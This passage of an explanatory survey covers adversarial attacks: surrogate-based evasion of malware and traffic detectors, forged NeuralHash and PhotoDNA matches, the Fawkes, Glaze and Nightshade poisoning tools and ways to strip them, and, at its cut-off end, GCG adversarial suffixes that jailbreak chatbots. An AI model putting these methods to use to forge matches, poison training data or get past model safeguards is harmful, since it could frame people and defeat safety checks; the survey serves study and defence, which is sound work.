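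Over seven months, the copies' agreement with the products fell by only 1.59%. This casts some doubt on Proofpoint's claim that frequent updates protect a filter from copying, though spam rules may change faster than the patterns antivirus software looks for.

Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, followed the Proofpoint pattern more closely and did use gradients. Their target was a malware detector they had built from 200 decision trees. They trained a small neural network on its verdicts and attacked that network. The copy classified only 74% of files correctly, compared with 88% for the target. The single-step fast gradient sign method succeeded against the target 52.9% of the time, while projected gradient descent, which takes repeated steps, peaked at 45.2%. Alevcan and colleagues think the repeated steps exploited quirks of the copy that the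 target did not share.

Both rates count any wrong verdict as a success, including false alarms on harmless files and mistakes the target would have made anyway. The share of malware caught, a better measure of the danger, fell from 89.3% to 47.5% under the single-step attack. This drop is an upper limit on the attack's effect. The researchers altered measurements taken from files, such as size and number of sections, without rebuilding the files, so some of the altered measurements may not correspond to any working program. The procedure takes less than 15 minutes on ordinary hardware.

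### Surrogates for traffic classifiers

Network-traffic classifiers examine connections for signs of an intrusion. In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, Alatawi (2026) used IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox to prepare eight attacks on one neural network, then tried them on 15 detectors, including that network. Three of the attacks, among them the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent, had median success rates of 82% to 88%, while others did far worse. That network and the other detectors were all trained on the same traffic dataset, which probably made the attacks transfer more easily than they would to a company's private detector.

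*Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (Li, 2026) describes an attack that never queried its targets. Li trained the surrogate, a set of decision trees, on public data and changed only features that a sender controls directly, such as the number of packets sent. The targets were seven language models that read a text description of each connection, another decision-tree detector, and a neural network. The table gives the average success rate of projected gradient descent on five public datasets. Decision trees have no usable gradient, so Li estimated one by changing each feature slightly and measuring the effect on the surrogate's output.

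| Dataset | Language models | Decision trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 28.6% | 32.0% | 0.9% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 29.3% | 32.7% | 6.4% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 69.1% | 47.8% | 22.2% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 54.0% | 7.5% | 1.4% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 30.8% | 44.1% | 3.9% |

Li attributes the low figures in the last column to a poor match between surrogate and target, and does not take them as proof that the neural network is robust. Agreement between surrogate and target was again a poor predictor of the attack's success. On RT-IoT2022, the decision-tree target matched the surrogate's answers 93% of the time, yet the attack rarely succeeded. The language models matched the surrogate's answers at most 68% of the time, and the attack worked against them in more than half of cases.

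The language models may simply be fragile. In a separate test on the same dataset, changes guided by the surrogate fooled one of them 60.7% of the time, but random changes of the same size fooled it 45.2% of the time. When Li presented the traffic in a different text format, random changes worked at least as well as guided ones. Much of the apparent transfer therefore did not require a surrogate. Like Alatawi, Li altered numerical descriptions of traffic and sent no real traffic.

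A more capable surrogate can make an attack more successful. *NetGuise* (2026) disguises internet traffic from classifiers that censors might use. Against one such classifier, it succeeded 84.2% of the time after training on the stronger of two surrogates and 72.6% after training on the weaker one. The weaker surrogate did especially badly against targets with a more advanced design. Demontis and colleagues had found that simpler surrogates often work better, so an attacker cannot choose a surrogate by complexity alone.

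Li also tried a greedy attack, which repeatedly picks the single feature with the most effect on the surrogate. It fooled the language models only 0.5% of the time on RT-IoT2022. It beat projected gradient descent in only one case, by 63.1% to 47.8%, against a target whose answers matched the surrogate's 98% of the time. Picking the most influential words out of a copied mail filter is a similar approach and probably needs a similarly close copy. The leaked scores gave Pearce and Landers a good chance of making one.

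## Apple's NeuralHash: from published model to forged match in hours

Apple had already put its NeuralHash model on customers' phones and Macs, so nobody had to build a copy from leaked scores, as Pearce and Landers did with Proofpoint's filter. NeuralHash was the core of Apple's plan to find known images of child sexual abuse among photos uploaded to iCloud, its online storage. In August 2021 a programmer published a way to extract and run the model, and within hours someone else had forged a match.

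### A fingerprint for pictures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of bits. With a cryptographic hash, changing a single pixel gives a completely different string. A perceptual hash is meant to stay the same, or nearly the same, when a picture is resized or compressed, so a company can recognise a known picture by storing only its hash. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which dates from 2009, does this with conventional image processing, while NeuralHash uses a neural network.

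*Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2021) describes how NeuralHash computes a hash. The software shrinks the picture to 360 by 360 pixels, and a network with 1.8 million weights turns it into 128 numbers. Apple trained the network to give similar numbers for altered versions of one picture and dissimilar numbers for different pictures. A fixed matrix then converts the 128 numbers into 96 others, y₁ to y₉₆. Bit i of the hash is 1 if yᵢ is positive and 0 otherwise.

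### Thirty matches and two further checks

Apple announced its plan in the first week of August. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF, 2021), a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse images from the internet, called the plan "promising".

According to a security review by Apple (2021), each phone would carry an encrypted list of hashes of known abuse images. Child-protection organisations, including the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), would supply the hashes. Apple would use a hash only if at least two organisations under different governments had submitted it. The phone would hash each photo being uploaded to iCloud, compare the hash with the list and attach the encrypted result to the photo.

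Apple's servers could decrypt the matches only once an account had passed a threshold number of them, initially 30. A second perceptual hash, which Apple kept secret, would then check low-resolution copies of the matching photos. Finally, an employee would look at the copies before Apple closed the account and reported it.

Apple had compared 100 million ordinary photographs with NCMEC's hashes and found three false matches. To be cautious, it assumed a much higher rate of one in a million, and chose the threshold to keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion. At the assumed rate, a library of a million photos would contain one false match on average, and the chance of 30 would be less than one in 10³².

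That calculation is valid only if the errors are independent. Sarah Jamie Lewis, one of the critics in the round-up *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021), pointed out that a burst of shots of the same subject could trigger several matches at once. A forger does not rely on chance, and making 30 forgeries takes only about 30 times as much work as making one.

### 18 August 2021

The NeuralHash model had been in iOS since at least version 14.3, under disguised names. A programmer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar worked out how to extract it and published instructions, along with a program that converts it to a standard format for neural networks. Vice's *Apple defends its anti-child abuse imagery tech after claims of hash collisions* dates the release to Wednesday 18 August, though The Verge, in a passage quoted by OSNews, says Tuesday. Anyone with a recent Mac could now get the model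 and load it into ordinary machine-learning software without doing the specialist work of reverse engineering.

At 08:43 UTC on the 18th, a reader in the Hacker News thread *Convert Apple NeuralHash model for CSAM Detection to ONNX* (2021) wondered how hard it would be to alter an image so that it matched a chosen hash. By 19:11, the site had separate threads about Apple's response and about a successful collision, meaning two different images with the same hash. Cory Cornelius had made an artificial image with the same hash as a photograph of a dog. Gizmodo's *Apple's not digging itself out of this one* puts the gap between the code and the collision at "a couple of hours".

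He could work that quickly because the method already existed and only the model had been missing. *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions* (Dolhansky and Canton-Ferrer, 2020) had shown how to forge exact matches the year before, and another Hacker News reader linked to an earlier demonstration that worked on any hash built from a neural network. By early September a website was showing pictures of kittens that all had the same hash as a picture of a dog, and by October Struppek and colleagues could cite three public tools for forging matches.

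Apple told Vice that the published model was a generic version, not the final one. It also said the algorithm was never meant to be secret, and pointed to the second hash and the human reviewers. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, expected the final version to have the same weakness unless Apple changed the hash before launch.

### Why a gradient beats 280 trillion guesses

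A 96-bit hash has 2⁹⁶ possible values. If every value were equally likely, two unrelated images would match with a probability of 1 in 2⁹⁶. But N images form about N²/2 pairs, so the number of matches to expect among them is

N²/2 ÷ 2⁹⁶

Someone hashing random pictures would need to try about 2⁴⁸ of them, or 280 trillion, to have an even chance of finding two that match.

Framing a person by this method is much harder, because the forged image has to match a hash on Apple's list. Matching one particular hash by chance takes about 2⁹⁶ attempts, or 8 × 10²⁸. Matching any one of 20,580 hashes would still take about 4 × 10²⁴.

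A gradient removes the need for luck. The bits themselves are no help, since a tiny change to the picture usually leaves all 96 as they were. But an attacker who can read the model also sees the numbers y₁ to y₉₆ from which the bits come. Struppek and colleagues used a loss that measures how far these numbers are from having the right signs:

L(x) = average over i of max(0, −sᵢyᵢ)

Here sᵢ is +1 if the target's bit i is 1, and −1 if it is 0. Suppose a hash has three bits and the target is 1, 1, 0. If the picture gives 0.4, −0.2 and 0.1, its hash is 1, 0, 1. The first bit is right and adds nothing to the loss, while the other two add 0.2 and 0.1, for an average of 0.1. If a small change to the pixels then moves the second number from −0.2 to −0.1, the loss falls by a third, though the hash is still 1, 0, 1. Someone who sees only the bits can't tell that the change helped, but someone with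 the gradient can also work out which pixels to change next.

The full attack also rewards similarity to the original picture, so that the result doesn't look damaged.

### Forging matches for 10,000 photographs

Struppek and colleagues extracted the model from a Mac and rebuilt it in PyTorch, a common framework that computes gradients automatically. Across 100,000 test images, its hashes differed from those of a separately extracted copy by one bit in total. They used the hashes of 20,580 dog photographs in place of Apple's secret list, then tried to make each of 10,000 photographs of all kinds match one of the dog hashes.

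They succeeded with 90.81% of the photographs, after an average of 1,190 steps. Most of the altered pictures had patches of odd colour, which were sometimes conspicuous but often hard to notice. Their average similarity to the originals was 0.96, where 1 means identical.

The researchers made their task easier by aiming each photograph at the closest hash on the list instead of a prescribed one. If the bits were random and independent, two unrelated hashes would differ in about 48 places, but the closest of 20,580 would typically differ in just under 30. A real forger would need a large collection of listed hashes to do the same. The researchers also tested only against NeuralHash, so their results don't show how often forgeries would get past Apple's second hash or its reviewers.

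Struppek and colleagues also tested the opposite attack, in which someone alters a picture so that it no longer matches. They changed the hash of every photograph, usually with differences too small to see. In the main test they counted a single changed bit as success. A system that accepted near matches might still have caught those pictures, but they also achieved larger changes to the hash every time. Ordinary photo editing, which requires no access to the model, changed many hashes too.

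They recommended against installing NeuralHash or any similar system on people's devices. Hiding the model would make gradient-based attacks much harder, but a company can hardly hide a model that runs on its customers' phones. Apple had presented this openness as a safeguard, since outsiders could inspect the software and confirm that it did only what Apple said, but attackers can use the same access to compute the model's gradient.

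### What did the forgery prove?

On the day of the collision, Schneier (2021) wrote in *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* that the plan had been "a bad idea from the start". He thought Apple had considered the cryptography but not how people might attack the system as a whole. Ryan Duff, a longtime iPhone security researcher, told Vice that an ordinary user's own photos had essentially no chance of matching, but that someone might be able to send that user an image that did.

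Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* argued the opposing case, that the collision meant "not much". It said that everyone who understood perceptual hashes already expected such forgeries. To use them against someone, a forger would need hashes from the secret list, which in practice meant having some of the illegal images. The forger would then have to get more than 30 forgeries into the victim's iCloud library and past both the second hash and a human reviewer. Nicholas Weaver, a researcher at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, told Vice that a forger could do no more than annoy Apple's reviewers with "garbage images" until Apple learned to filter them out.

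Schneier's criticism was too sweeping as a description of Apple's published design. According to the security review, the second hash was meant to reject images altered to cause false matches. MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) covered the review on 13 August, five days before the collision. Schneier later replied that he doubted the second hash had been part of the original plan, because the first specification did not mention it.

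It is harder to judge how much protection the second hash would have given. It had to be secret, so that nobody could compute its gradient, but it also had to make different mistakes from NeuralHash. Educated Guesswork gives the example of a second hash computed from the output of the first. The two hashes would look different, but any two images with the same first hash would also have the same second hash. Separate networks trained on similar pictures are a less extreme case, but attacks often transfer between them. Educated Guesswork suspected that Apple's second hash had a similar structure to NeuralHash and wanted Apple to publish how often the two made the same mistakes.

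9to5Mac's *Apple CSAM system tricked, but easy to guard against* describes a test of the idea by the computer-vision company Roboflow. Roboflow gave Cornelius's pair of images to CLIP, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, which told them apart easily. This was encouraging for Apple, but the test used only one pair, and Cornelius had not tried to fool CLIP.

The sceptics therefore had good reason to say that nobody had shown how to get an innocent person reported. But nobody outside Apple had tested the remaining checks either, so the public had only Apple's word for how well they worked. Critics also had objections that did not depend on forgery. Jonathan Mayer, who had co-written a peer-reviewed paper on building a similar system, said his team had concluded that the technology was dangerous precisely because they understood how it worked. Struppek and colleagues worried that governments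 could have other material added to the list. Apple answered that it would refuse such requests and that its reviewers would report only child abuse images.

### Attacks without the weights

Hiding the weights might not have been enough to protect NeuralHash. Bhatia and Meng (2022), in *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash*, found that the function is roughly linear, like the pixel scorer described earlier. This let them evade matches and forge near matches without the model's weights. But Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Adversarial Security of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms*, found that NeuralHash, PhotoDNA and Facebook's PDQ all resisted attackers who had no access to the model and worked under realistic constraints. The findings may differ because the two teams had different definitions of a realistic attack.

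Collisions can also occur without an attacker. On 19 August 2021, the day after the forgery, Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (2021) reported two pairs of unaltered photographs with identical hashes in ImageNet, a large public image collection. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel showed in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (USENIX Security conference, 2026) that accidental collisions are much more common with pictures of faces. They hashed 202,599 face images and the same number of other images, then counted matches between visibly different pictures.

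| Images | False matches | Images hashed before the first |
|---|---|---|
| No people | 0 | none found |
| Faces | 12 | about 70,000 |
| Faces, medium blur | 126 | about 6,200 |
| Faces, heavy blur | 270 | about 3,100 |

The figure of 280 trillion assumes that each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, independent of the others. This was nearly true for pictures without people, but for faces, 30 of the 96 bits took the same value more than 65% of the time, and many bits were correlated. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel calculated that NeuralHash produces as many accidental matches among faces as an ideal 31-bit hash.

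These results do not directly contradict Apple's count of three false matches in 100 million. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel looked for a match between any two pictures in a collection, which gives far more chances of a match than comparing each picture with a fixed list. The faces they tested were also mostly front-on portraits of celebrities, and they had no access to real abuse images. But Apple measured its low error rate on ordinary photographs, so the new results are a good reason to measure the rate for faces separately. Apple told the researchers that it had reproduced all their results and was looking for solutions.

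### PhotoDNA loses its secrecy

PhotoDNA is the more pressing case because, unlike NeuralHash, it is in daily use at many companies. Its hash has 1,152 bits, and it treats two pictures as the same if the distance between their hashes is below a threshold. Microsoft has not published the threshold, but earlier research recommended a value between 150 and 175 and reported no false matches below 200. On the same faces, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found one false match at a threshold of 150 and 32 at 175. PhotoDNA also missed 24.1% of duplicates at 150 and 17.8% at 175.

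Microsoft never published the PhotoDNA algorithm either. Leaked code let researchers run it but not see the mathematics. In *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) worked out a mathematical description that gives the same hashes as PhotoDNA on a large set of test images. The description is differentiable, so gradient-based attacks work on it even though it contains no neural network. Earlier attacks had needed hours on many machines and produced only near matches. With the description, the researchers forged exact matches in seconds or minutes on a laptop, and their attacks succeeded close to 100% of the time. According to CyberInsider, Microsoft confirmed that at least some of the attacks affect the version now in use.

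Secrecy slowed attacks on PhotoDNA for 17 years, while a forged NeuralHash match appeared within a few hours of the model becoming public. Companies that run PhotoDNA on their own servers can still have people check a match against the full picture, but Apple's reviewers would have seen only a low-resolution copy.

### Apple withdraws the plan

Apple postponed the launch within weeks of the forgery and cancelled the plan in December 2022. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel attribute the withdrawal to strong criticism over privacy and security. The public record doesn't show how much the forged match contributed compared with the wider protest.

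NeuralHash stayed on Apple's devices, and Apple has not disclosed what it is for. Around the end of 2023, Apple replaced the model without explanation. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel ran the new version and found about as many accidental matches as with the old one among unblurred faces, and more among blurred ones. Nobody had yet reverse-engineered the new model, so they could get its hashes but not compute its gradients.

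## One-click tools for the public: Fawkes, Glaze and Nightshade

The people who forged NeuralHash matches could program and understood neural networks, but a laboratory at the University of Chicago has packaged gradient-based methods for people who can do neither. People use its three free programs to alter their pictures before putting them online. The laboratory released Fawkes in 2020 to stop facial-recognition companies from identifying people by their photographs, Glaze in 2023 to stop image generators from copying an artist's style, and Nightshade in 2024 to damage generators trained on pictures without permission.

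These altered pictures spoil a model that someone later trains on them, which researchers call data poisoning. They do not have to fool a finished model. Whether this is an attack or a defence depends on whose system is at stake. In *Fawkes*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) called the tool's users the "attackers" and the companies tracking them the "targets". In the same laboratory's later work on Glaze, the attacker is the person who copies the artist. In both cases, the users change only their own pictures, and a company that does not train on those pictures is not harmed by them.

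### Fawkes

A facial-recognition system runs each photograph through a feature extractor, a network that turns a face into a list of numbers. Different photographs of one person should give similar lists. To put a name to a new photograph, the system looks for the person whose stored photographs have the closest numbers. Fawkes alters the photographs that the system will store, by adding what its creators call a cloak:

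minimize over δ: distance( Φ(x + δ), Φ(x_T) ), keeping the visible change below ρ

Here Φ is the feature extractor, x is the user's photograph, δ is the cloak and x_T is a photograph of somebody else. The program picks that person from a public collection for having features very unlike the user's. It then uses the gradient to adjust δ until the cloaked photograph has nearly the same features as x_T, though it still looks like the user.

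Suppose a single number described each face. Alice's real photographs score about 2, Bob's about 4 and a stranger's 10. Alice cloaks her photographs until they score 9, close to the stranger's, and a company collects them and records 9 as her score. When a street camera later films her real face, which scores 2, the closest match on file is Bob, so the system misidentifies her as him. This works only if someone on file scores closer to Alice's real face than her cloaked photographs do. If the only other person on file scored 20, the system would still pick Alice. The stranger doesn't need to be on file. In tests by Shan and colleagues, the cloak worked 68% of the time against a system with only two people on file, and more than 99% of the time once there were more than six.

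Fawkes users cannot see the company's feature extractor, so the program uses a surrogate and relies on transfer. Shan and colleagues improved the transfer by adversarially training the surrogate, based on the findings of Demontis and colleagues. They then uploaded 50 cloaked photographs of one team member to three commercial services and checked whether the services recognised that person in 32 uncloaked photographs. The table gives the share they failed to recognise.

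| Service | No cloak | Cloak from an ordinary surrogate | Cloak from an adversarially trained surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure Face | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 0% | 34% | 100% |
| Face++ | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The user had to supply only the photographs and a computer. Fawkes had 500,000 downloads by April 2021 and 840,000 by May 2022.

### One chance to protect a picture

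Fawkes has a weakness that a better surrogate cannot fix. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues pointed out in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021) that users must choose the cloak before they publish a picture, while the company chooses its model afterwards. Users cannot change a copy the company has already saved, so the cloak on that copy has to fool every model the company will ever use.

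If each year's new models had a 30% chance of resisting a given cloak, the cloak would have a 70% chance of lasting one year but only a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of lasting five. Faces change slowly, so a photograph of someone at 20 can still identify them at 30.

Someone who sends an altered picture to a finished model can keep adapting it until something works, because the service has already committed to that model. People who poison training data have to act first, which gives the advantage to whoever later trains a model on that data.

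Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested this on photographs of 530 celebrities. For each of 20 celebrities in turn, they cloaked all of that person's "online" pictures and measured how often a face model failed to recognise the person in ordinary pictures. Against a standard model, two versions of Fawkes and a similar tool called LowKey gave error rates of 55% to 77%, compared with 8% for unprotected people.

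The researchers then tested what a company that knows about the tools could do. They ran the public programs on pictures of half the celebrities and trained the model to produce the same features for each picture with and without its cloak. The error rate for protected users fell to that of the average person. They also trained a detector that caught 99.8% of cloaked pictures, and 99.8% of the pictures it flagged were cloaked. Neither method required them to know how the tools worked, because anyone could run the tools and collect the output.

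A company could also simply wait. The original Fawkes substantially affected only the model its creators had used as a surrogate. Version 1.0, from April 2021, caused a 100% error rate on its own newer surrogate and transferred to several other models. But it failed against MagFace, a face model published the month before, and against one the researchers had adapted from CLIP. LowKey fooled MagFace but not the CLIP model.

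Updating the software did not protect people who had used the old version. When half of a person's pictures carried the original cloak and half the new one, the recognition model's error rate was only 6%, even though the new cloak alone could defeat that model completely. A single uncloaked picture online also greatly weakened the protection.

These results seem to conflict with Fawkes's perfect scores on commercial services, but those scores came from photographs of one person and from the services as they were in 2020. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested more people and seven face models, so their results are a better guide to how well cloaks work when the model changes. Their tidy celebrity portraits may have made recognition easier than it would be in practice. But they counted only the model's first guess, whereas police looking for a suspect could check a list of 50. They concluded that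 people who want privacy from facial recognition need laws rather than software.

### Glaze

Glaze began with an email from Kim Van Deun, a digital fantasy artist who had heard about the laboratory's work on facial recognition and asked for help, according to University of Chicago Magazine's *Poisoning the machine*. Artists were worried about style mimicry. Anyone can download Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, and fine-tune it (train it a little further) on a few works by one artist so that it produces new pictures in that artist's style. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) report in *Glaze* that as few as 20 works are enough and that the training takes under 20 minutes on an inexpensive graphics card.

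Stable Diffusion does not learn from pixels directly. An encoder first compresses each picture into a shorter list of numbers, and the generator learns from those. Glaze makes a private copy of the artwork in a very different style, using an existing style-transfer model. It then alters the original so that the encoder gives it nearly the same numbers as the copy:

minimize over δ: ‖ E(x + δ) − E(Ω(x, T)) ‖, keeping the visible change below p

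E is the encoder, x is the artwork, and Ω(x, T) is the copy of x in style T. If the artwork is a realistic charcoal portrait and T is abstract painting, people still see the realistic portrait, but a generator trained on it learns a style closer to abstract painting.

Fawkes had to work without knowing which feature extractor a company used. Glaze has an easier task because most people who copy styles use Stable Diffusion, whose encoder is public, so Glaze can often compute gradients on the exact encoder they will use. Public image encoders can also make this shortcut possible against commercial services.

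Many artists work on phones or tablets and have no powerful graphics card. In August 2023 the laboratory therefore launched WebGlaze, a free website that does the computing on rented servers paid for by research grants. Artists can use it without programming skills.

More than 1,000 people from the art world took part in the laboratory's surveys. Shan and colleagues reported that Glaze disrupted mimicry more than 92% of the time under normal conditions and more than 85% of the time against attempts to bypass it. When artists had protected only a quarter of their online work, 87.2% of those surveyed still rated the protection as successful.

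Glaze had 740,000 downloads by June 2023, three months after its release. Ben Zhao, who leads the laboratory, told the university's magazine that it reached five million in 21 months and later almost seven million. The University of Cambridge puts Glaze and Nightshade together at almost nine million. These figures are signs of strong demand, but mostly from people protecting their own work, so they are weak evidence of demand among criminals. They may also overstate the number of users, because someone who installs every update may count several times. Nor are they evidence that the protection works, since a download does not show that anybody trained a model on the protected pictures.

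### Nightshade

Glaze interferes with one person's attempt to copy one artist, whereas Nightshade targets the base model, which a company trains on pictures from all over the web, so a successful attack changes what every user gets. Poisoning such a model had seemed impractical, because earlier attacks of this general kind on classifiers had needed to poison about 20% of the training data. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) noticed in *Nightshade* that any one concept takes up very little of the training data. In a widely used set of 600 million captioned pictures, more than 92% of concepts each appear in the captions of fewer than 240,000 pictures. To change what a model draws when someone asks for a dog, the poison has to outweigh only the pictures related to dogs.

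The crude way to do this is to publish pictures of cats with captions about dogs. In the researchers' tests, 500 to 1,000 such pictures could make a model draw cats instead, but a person or a program checking the captions would easily spot them. Nightshade hides the cat inside a genuine picture of a dog. It first has an image generator produce a typical cat, then alters the dog picture so that its features match the cat's:

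minimize over δ: ‖ F(x + δ) − F(x_a) ‖², keeping the visible change below p

F extracts a picture's features, x is the dog picture and x_a is the generated cat picture. The caption is still "dog" and people still see a dog, but the model learns to connect the word "dog" with a cat's features.

The poisoned pictures also influence the model more than ordinary ones do. Real photographs of dogs vary in breed, pose and background, so their effects on the model partly cancel out, like the random pixel changes in the earlier example. Nightshade's pictures all push the model towards the same target, a cat as the generator would draw it. Shan and colleagues found that about 100 of them were enough to corrupt a concept in each of four models, and 200 gave a success rate above 84%. Making one took an average of 94 seconds on a graphics card. The damage spread to related concepts, so poisoning "fantasy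 art" also affected "dragon". Poisoning 250 concepts in one model left it unable to draw anything meaningful.

The figure of 100 needs context because three of the four models were existing ones that the researchers updated with 100,000 new pictures. If about 0.1% of those showed dogs, as in the large dataset, the poison competed with only about 100 ordinary dog pictures. For the model trained from scratch, the attack needed poison equal to about 2% of the clean pictures related to a concept. A collection of 600 million pictures would contain roughly 600,000 of dogs. If the ratio holds at that scale, poisoning a new model trained on the collection would take about 12,000 pictures, which a crowd could produce but a lone artist could not.

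Nightshade may have enough users to damage a model, since it was downloaded 250,000 times within five days of its release in January 2024. But those users would have to poison the same concepts, and a company would have to collect enough of their pictures. Shan and colleagues wanted to make unauthorised collection risky enough that companies would respect requests not to collect artists' work, though they did not expect every artist to break a model.

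### Removing the protection

The published answers to Glaze came mainly from university researchers, who told the Chicago laboratory about their work in advance. In October 2023, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *IMPRESS*, exploited a side effect of the cloak. If someone compresses an ordinary picture with Stable Diffusion's encoder and then decodes it, the result looks much like the original. A glazed picture comes back visibly changed, because the encoder has given it the numbers of another style. IMPRESS adjusts the glazed picture until it survives the round trip:

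minimize over x: ‖ x − D(E(x)) ‖² + a penalty if x no longer resembles the glazed picture

D is the decoder. To solve this, Cao and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which attackers also use. They trained generators on works from a public art collection and used two automatic classifiers to evaluate the results. The table gives the share of generated pictures for which the artist's style was among a classifier's top three predictions.

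| Training pictures | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 90.8% | 95.4% |
| Glazed | 42.5% | 42.9% |
| Glazed, then cleaned with IMPRESS | 87.0% | 82.3% |

Cao and colleagues also tried to strengthen Glaze by making its cloaks survive encoding and decoding, but IMPRESS still brought the first classifier's score back to 81.9%. They suspect that this goal conflicts with cloaking itself, which works by making the encoder misrepresent the picture.

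The Chicago laboratory ran the IMPRESS code and criticised its evaluation. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) objected that Cao and colleagues had concentrated on famous dead painters, whose styles Stable Diffusion already knew. When they tested IMPRESS on two living artists, one of them Van Deun, the cleaned pictures led to mimicry full of flaws. They also objected to the automatic scores, because a classifier will recognise a terrible cubist painting as cubist. Their own evidence consisted of example pictures from four artists, so it showed that IMPRESS could fail but not how often. They also raised the unsettled question of whether removing Glaze violates US copyright law, which forbids people to circumvent some technical protections.

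Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, answered both objections with a larger study that used human judges. They tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, on five historical and five living artists. They protected 18 pictures per artist, tried four ways of removing the protection, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the results and generated pictures from ten prompts. Crowd workers compared each picture with one from a generator trained on the same artist's unprotected work. The score is the share of judgements that favoured the picture made from protected art, so it is near 0% if the protection held and 50% if none was left.

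The best single method was noisy upscaling, which adds random noise to the picture and then runs it through a free model that enlarges pictures and fills in detail. The upscaler's developers had trained it on noisy pictures, so it removes the noise and much of the cloak. The median score was above 40% for each of the three tools, and living artists fared no better than historical ones. The method uses no gradients and doesn't require knowing how the protection works. A more complicated method that used the model's internals was not significantly better.

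Glaze scored 30% even when the researchers did not try to remove it, whereas the laboratory's original results implied at most 10%. Hönig and colleagues traced the gap to small differences in the fine-tuning software, which the copyist chooses and the artist cannot control.

The judges in the study by Hönig and colleagues were not artists, because most artists the researchers approached were reluctant to help expose the tools' weaknesses. The researchers replied that people who buy art are often not artists either. The amount of protection also varied widely from one artist to another, and the tools gave artists no way to check how well protected they were, so Glaze's users may never know whether it worked on the pictures they publish. Someone attacking a chatbot or an image filter can usually see whether the attack worked.

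The Glaze team confirmed that noisy upscaling had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0. It argued that the method also destroys detail that the copyist wants, especially in faces and textured or high-contrast art. The team first tested its own version of the method, and acknowledged that the researchers' code produced better pictures. In June 2024 it released version 2.1 with changes to resist the attack, but the update did not protect copies of pictures that people had already downloaded.

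The team understood the study to be arguing that imperfect protection is worse than none, and compared Glaze to virus scanners and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers sometimes beat them. The comparison only partly works, because an updated spam filter protects all later mail, while a copyist can keep using an artist's old pictures indefinitely. For artists who would publish anyway, weak protection takes some time and lowers image quality somewhat, but it may still stop a careless copyist. The artists most at risk are those who would otherwise have kept their work offline. There may be many of them, since 53% of the artists in the laboratory's survey who posted work online expected to cut back or had already done so. On Glaze's website, the team warns artists that the tool is "not a permanent solution" and cites Radiya-Dixit's argument.

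### Tools that learn from the tools

In August 2025, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, turned the programs' popularity against them. Because anyone can run Glaze and Nightshade, the researchers could make as many protected pictures as they liked and train a network on them. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that this network ignores the subject of a picture and reconstructs only the hidden pattern. If the reconstruction contains enough information, LightShed treats the picture as protected and subtracts the pattern:

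x_clean = x − δ̂

where δ̂ is the network's estimate of the cloak. This works because the cloaks have a more regular structure than the pictures beneath them. The Chicago laboratory had kept Glaze's code closed to make such attacks harder, but the output alone was enough.

LightShed identified 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and did not flag any ordinary ones. Detection alone might suit the artists, because a company that discards every Nightshade picture is doing what they asked. The threat comes from removing Nightshade's alterations, which lets the company use the picture. On the LightShed project page, Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi, one of the researchers, calls the work "a chance to co-evolve defenses" and offers to help artists develop stronger tools.

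By 2026, removing the protection from an image had become as easy as adding it. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) asked general-purpose image models, including one from OpenAI, to remove the noise from protected pictures. They ran eight case studies covering six kinds of protection, including watermarks and a tool against deepfakes. In four of the studies, they compared the general models with purpose-built removal methods, including noisy upscaling and LightShed, and the general models did better. Their study with human judges covered Mist rather than Glaze. Larger and newer models removed more of the protection.

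Pleimling and colleagues also tried to build protections that took these models into account, but failed with both schemes they chose. They see more promise in hiding the protection in broad, gradual changes across a picture than in fine detail. One watermark already does this, but they destroyed it by cropping the picture by 0.7%.

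## Adversarial suffixes for language models: from a 2023 paper to an installable package

Glaze and Nightshade change pixels slightly, but words can't be changed that way, which for years kept gradient-based attacks from working reliably on chatbots. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, got around this with a method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). It searches for an adversarial suffix, a string of apparent gibberish that makes a chatbot answer a request it would normally refuse. Researchers call any input that does this a jailbreak. Before GCG, people mostly wrote jailbreaks by hand.

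### Why gradients are harder to use on text

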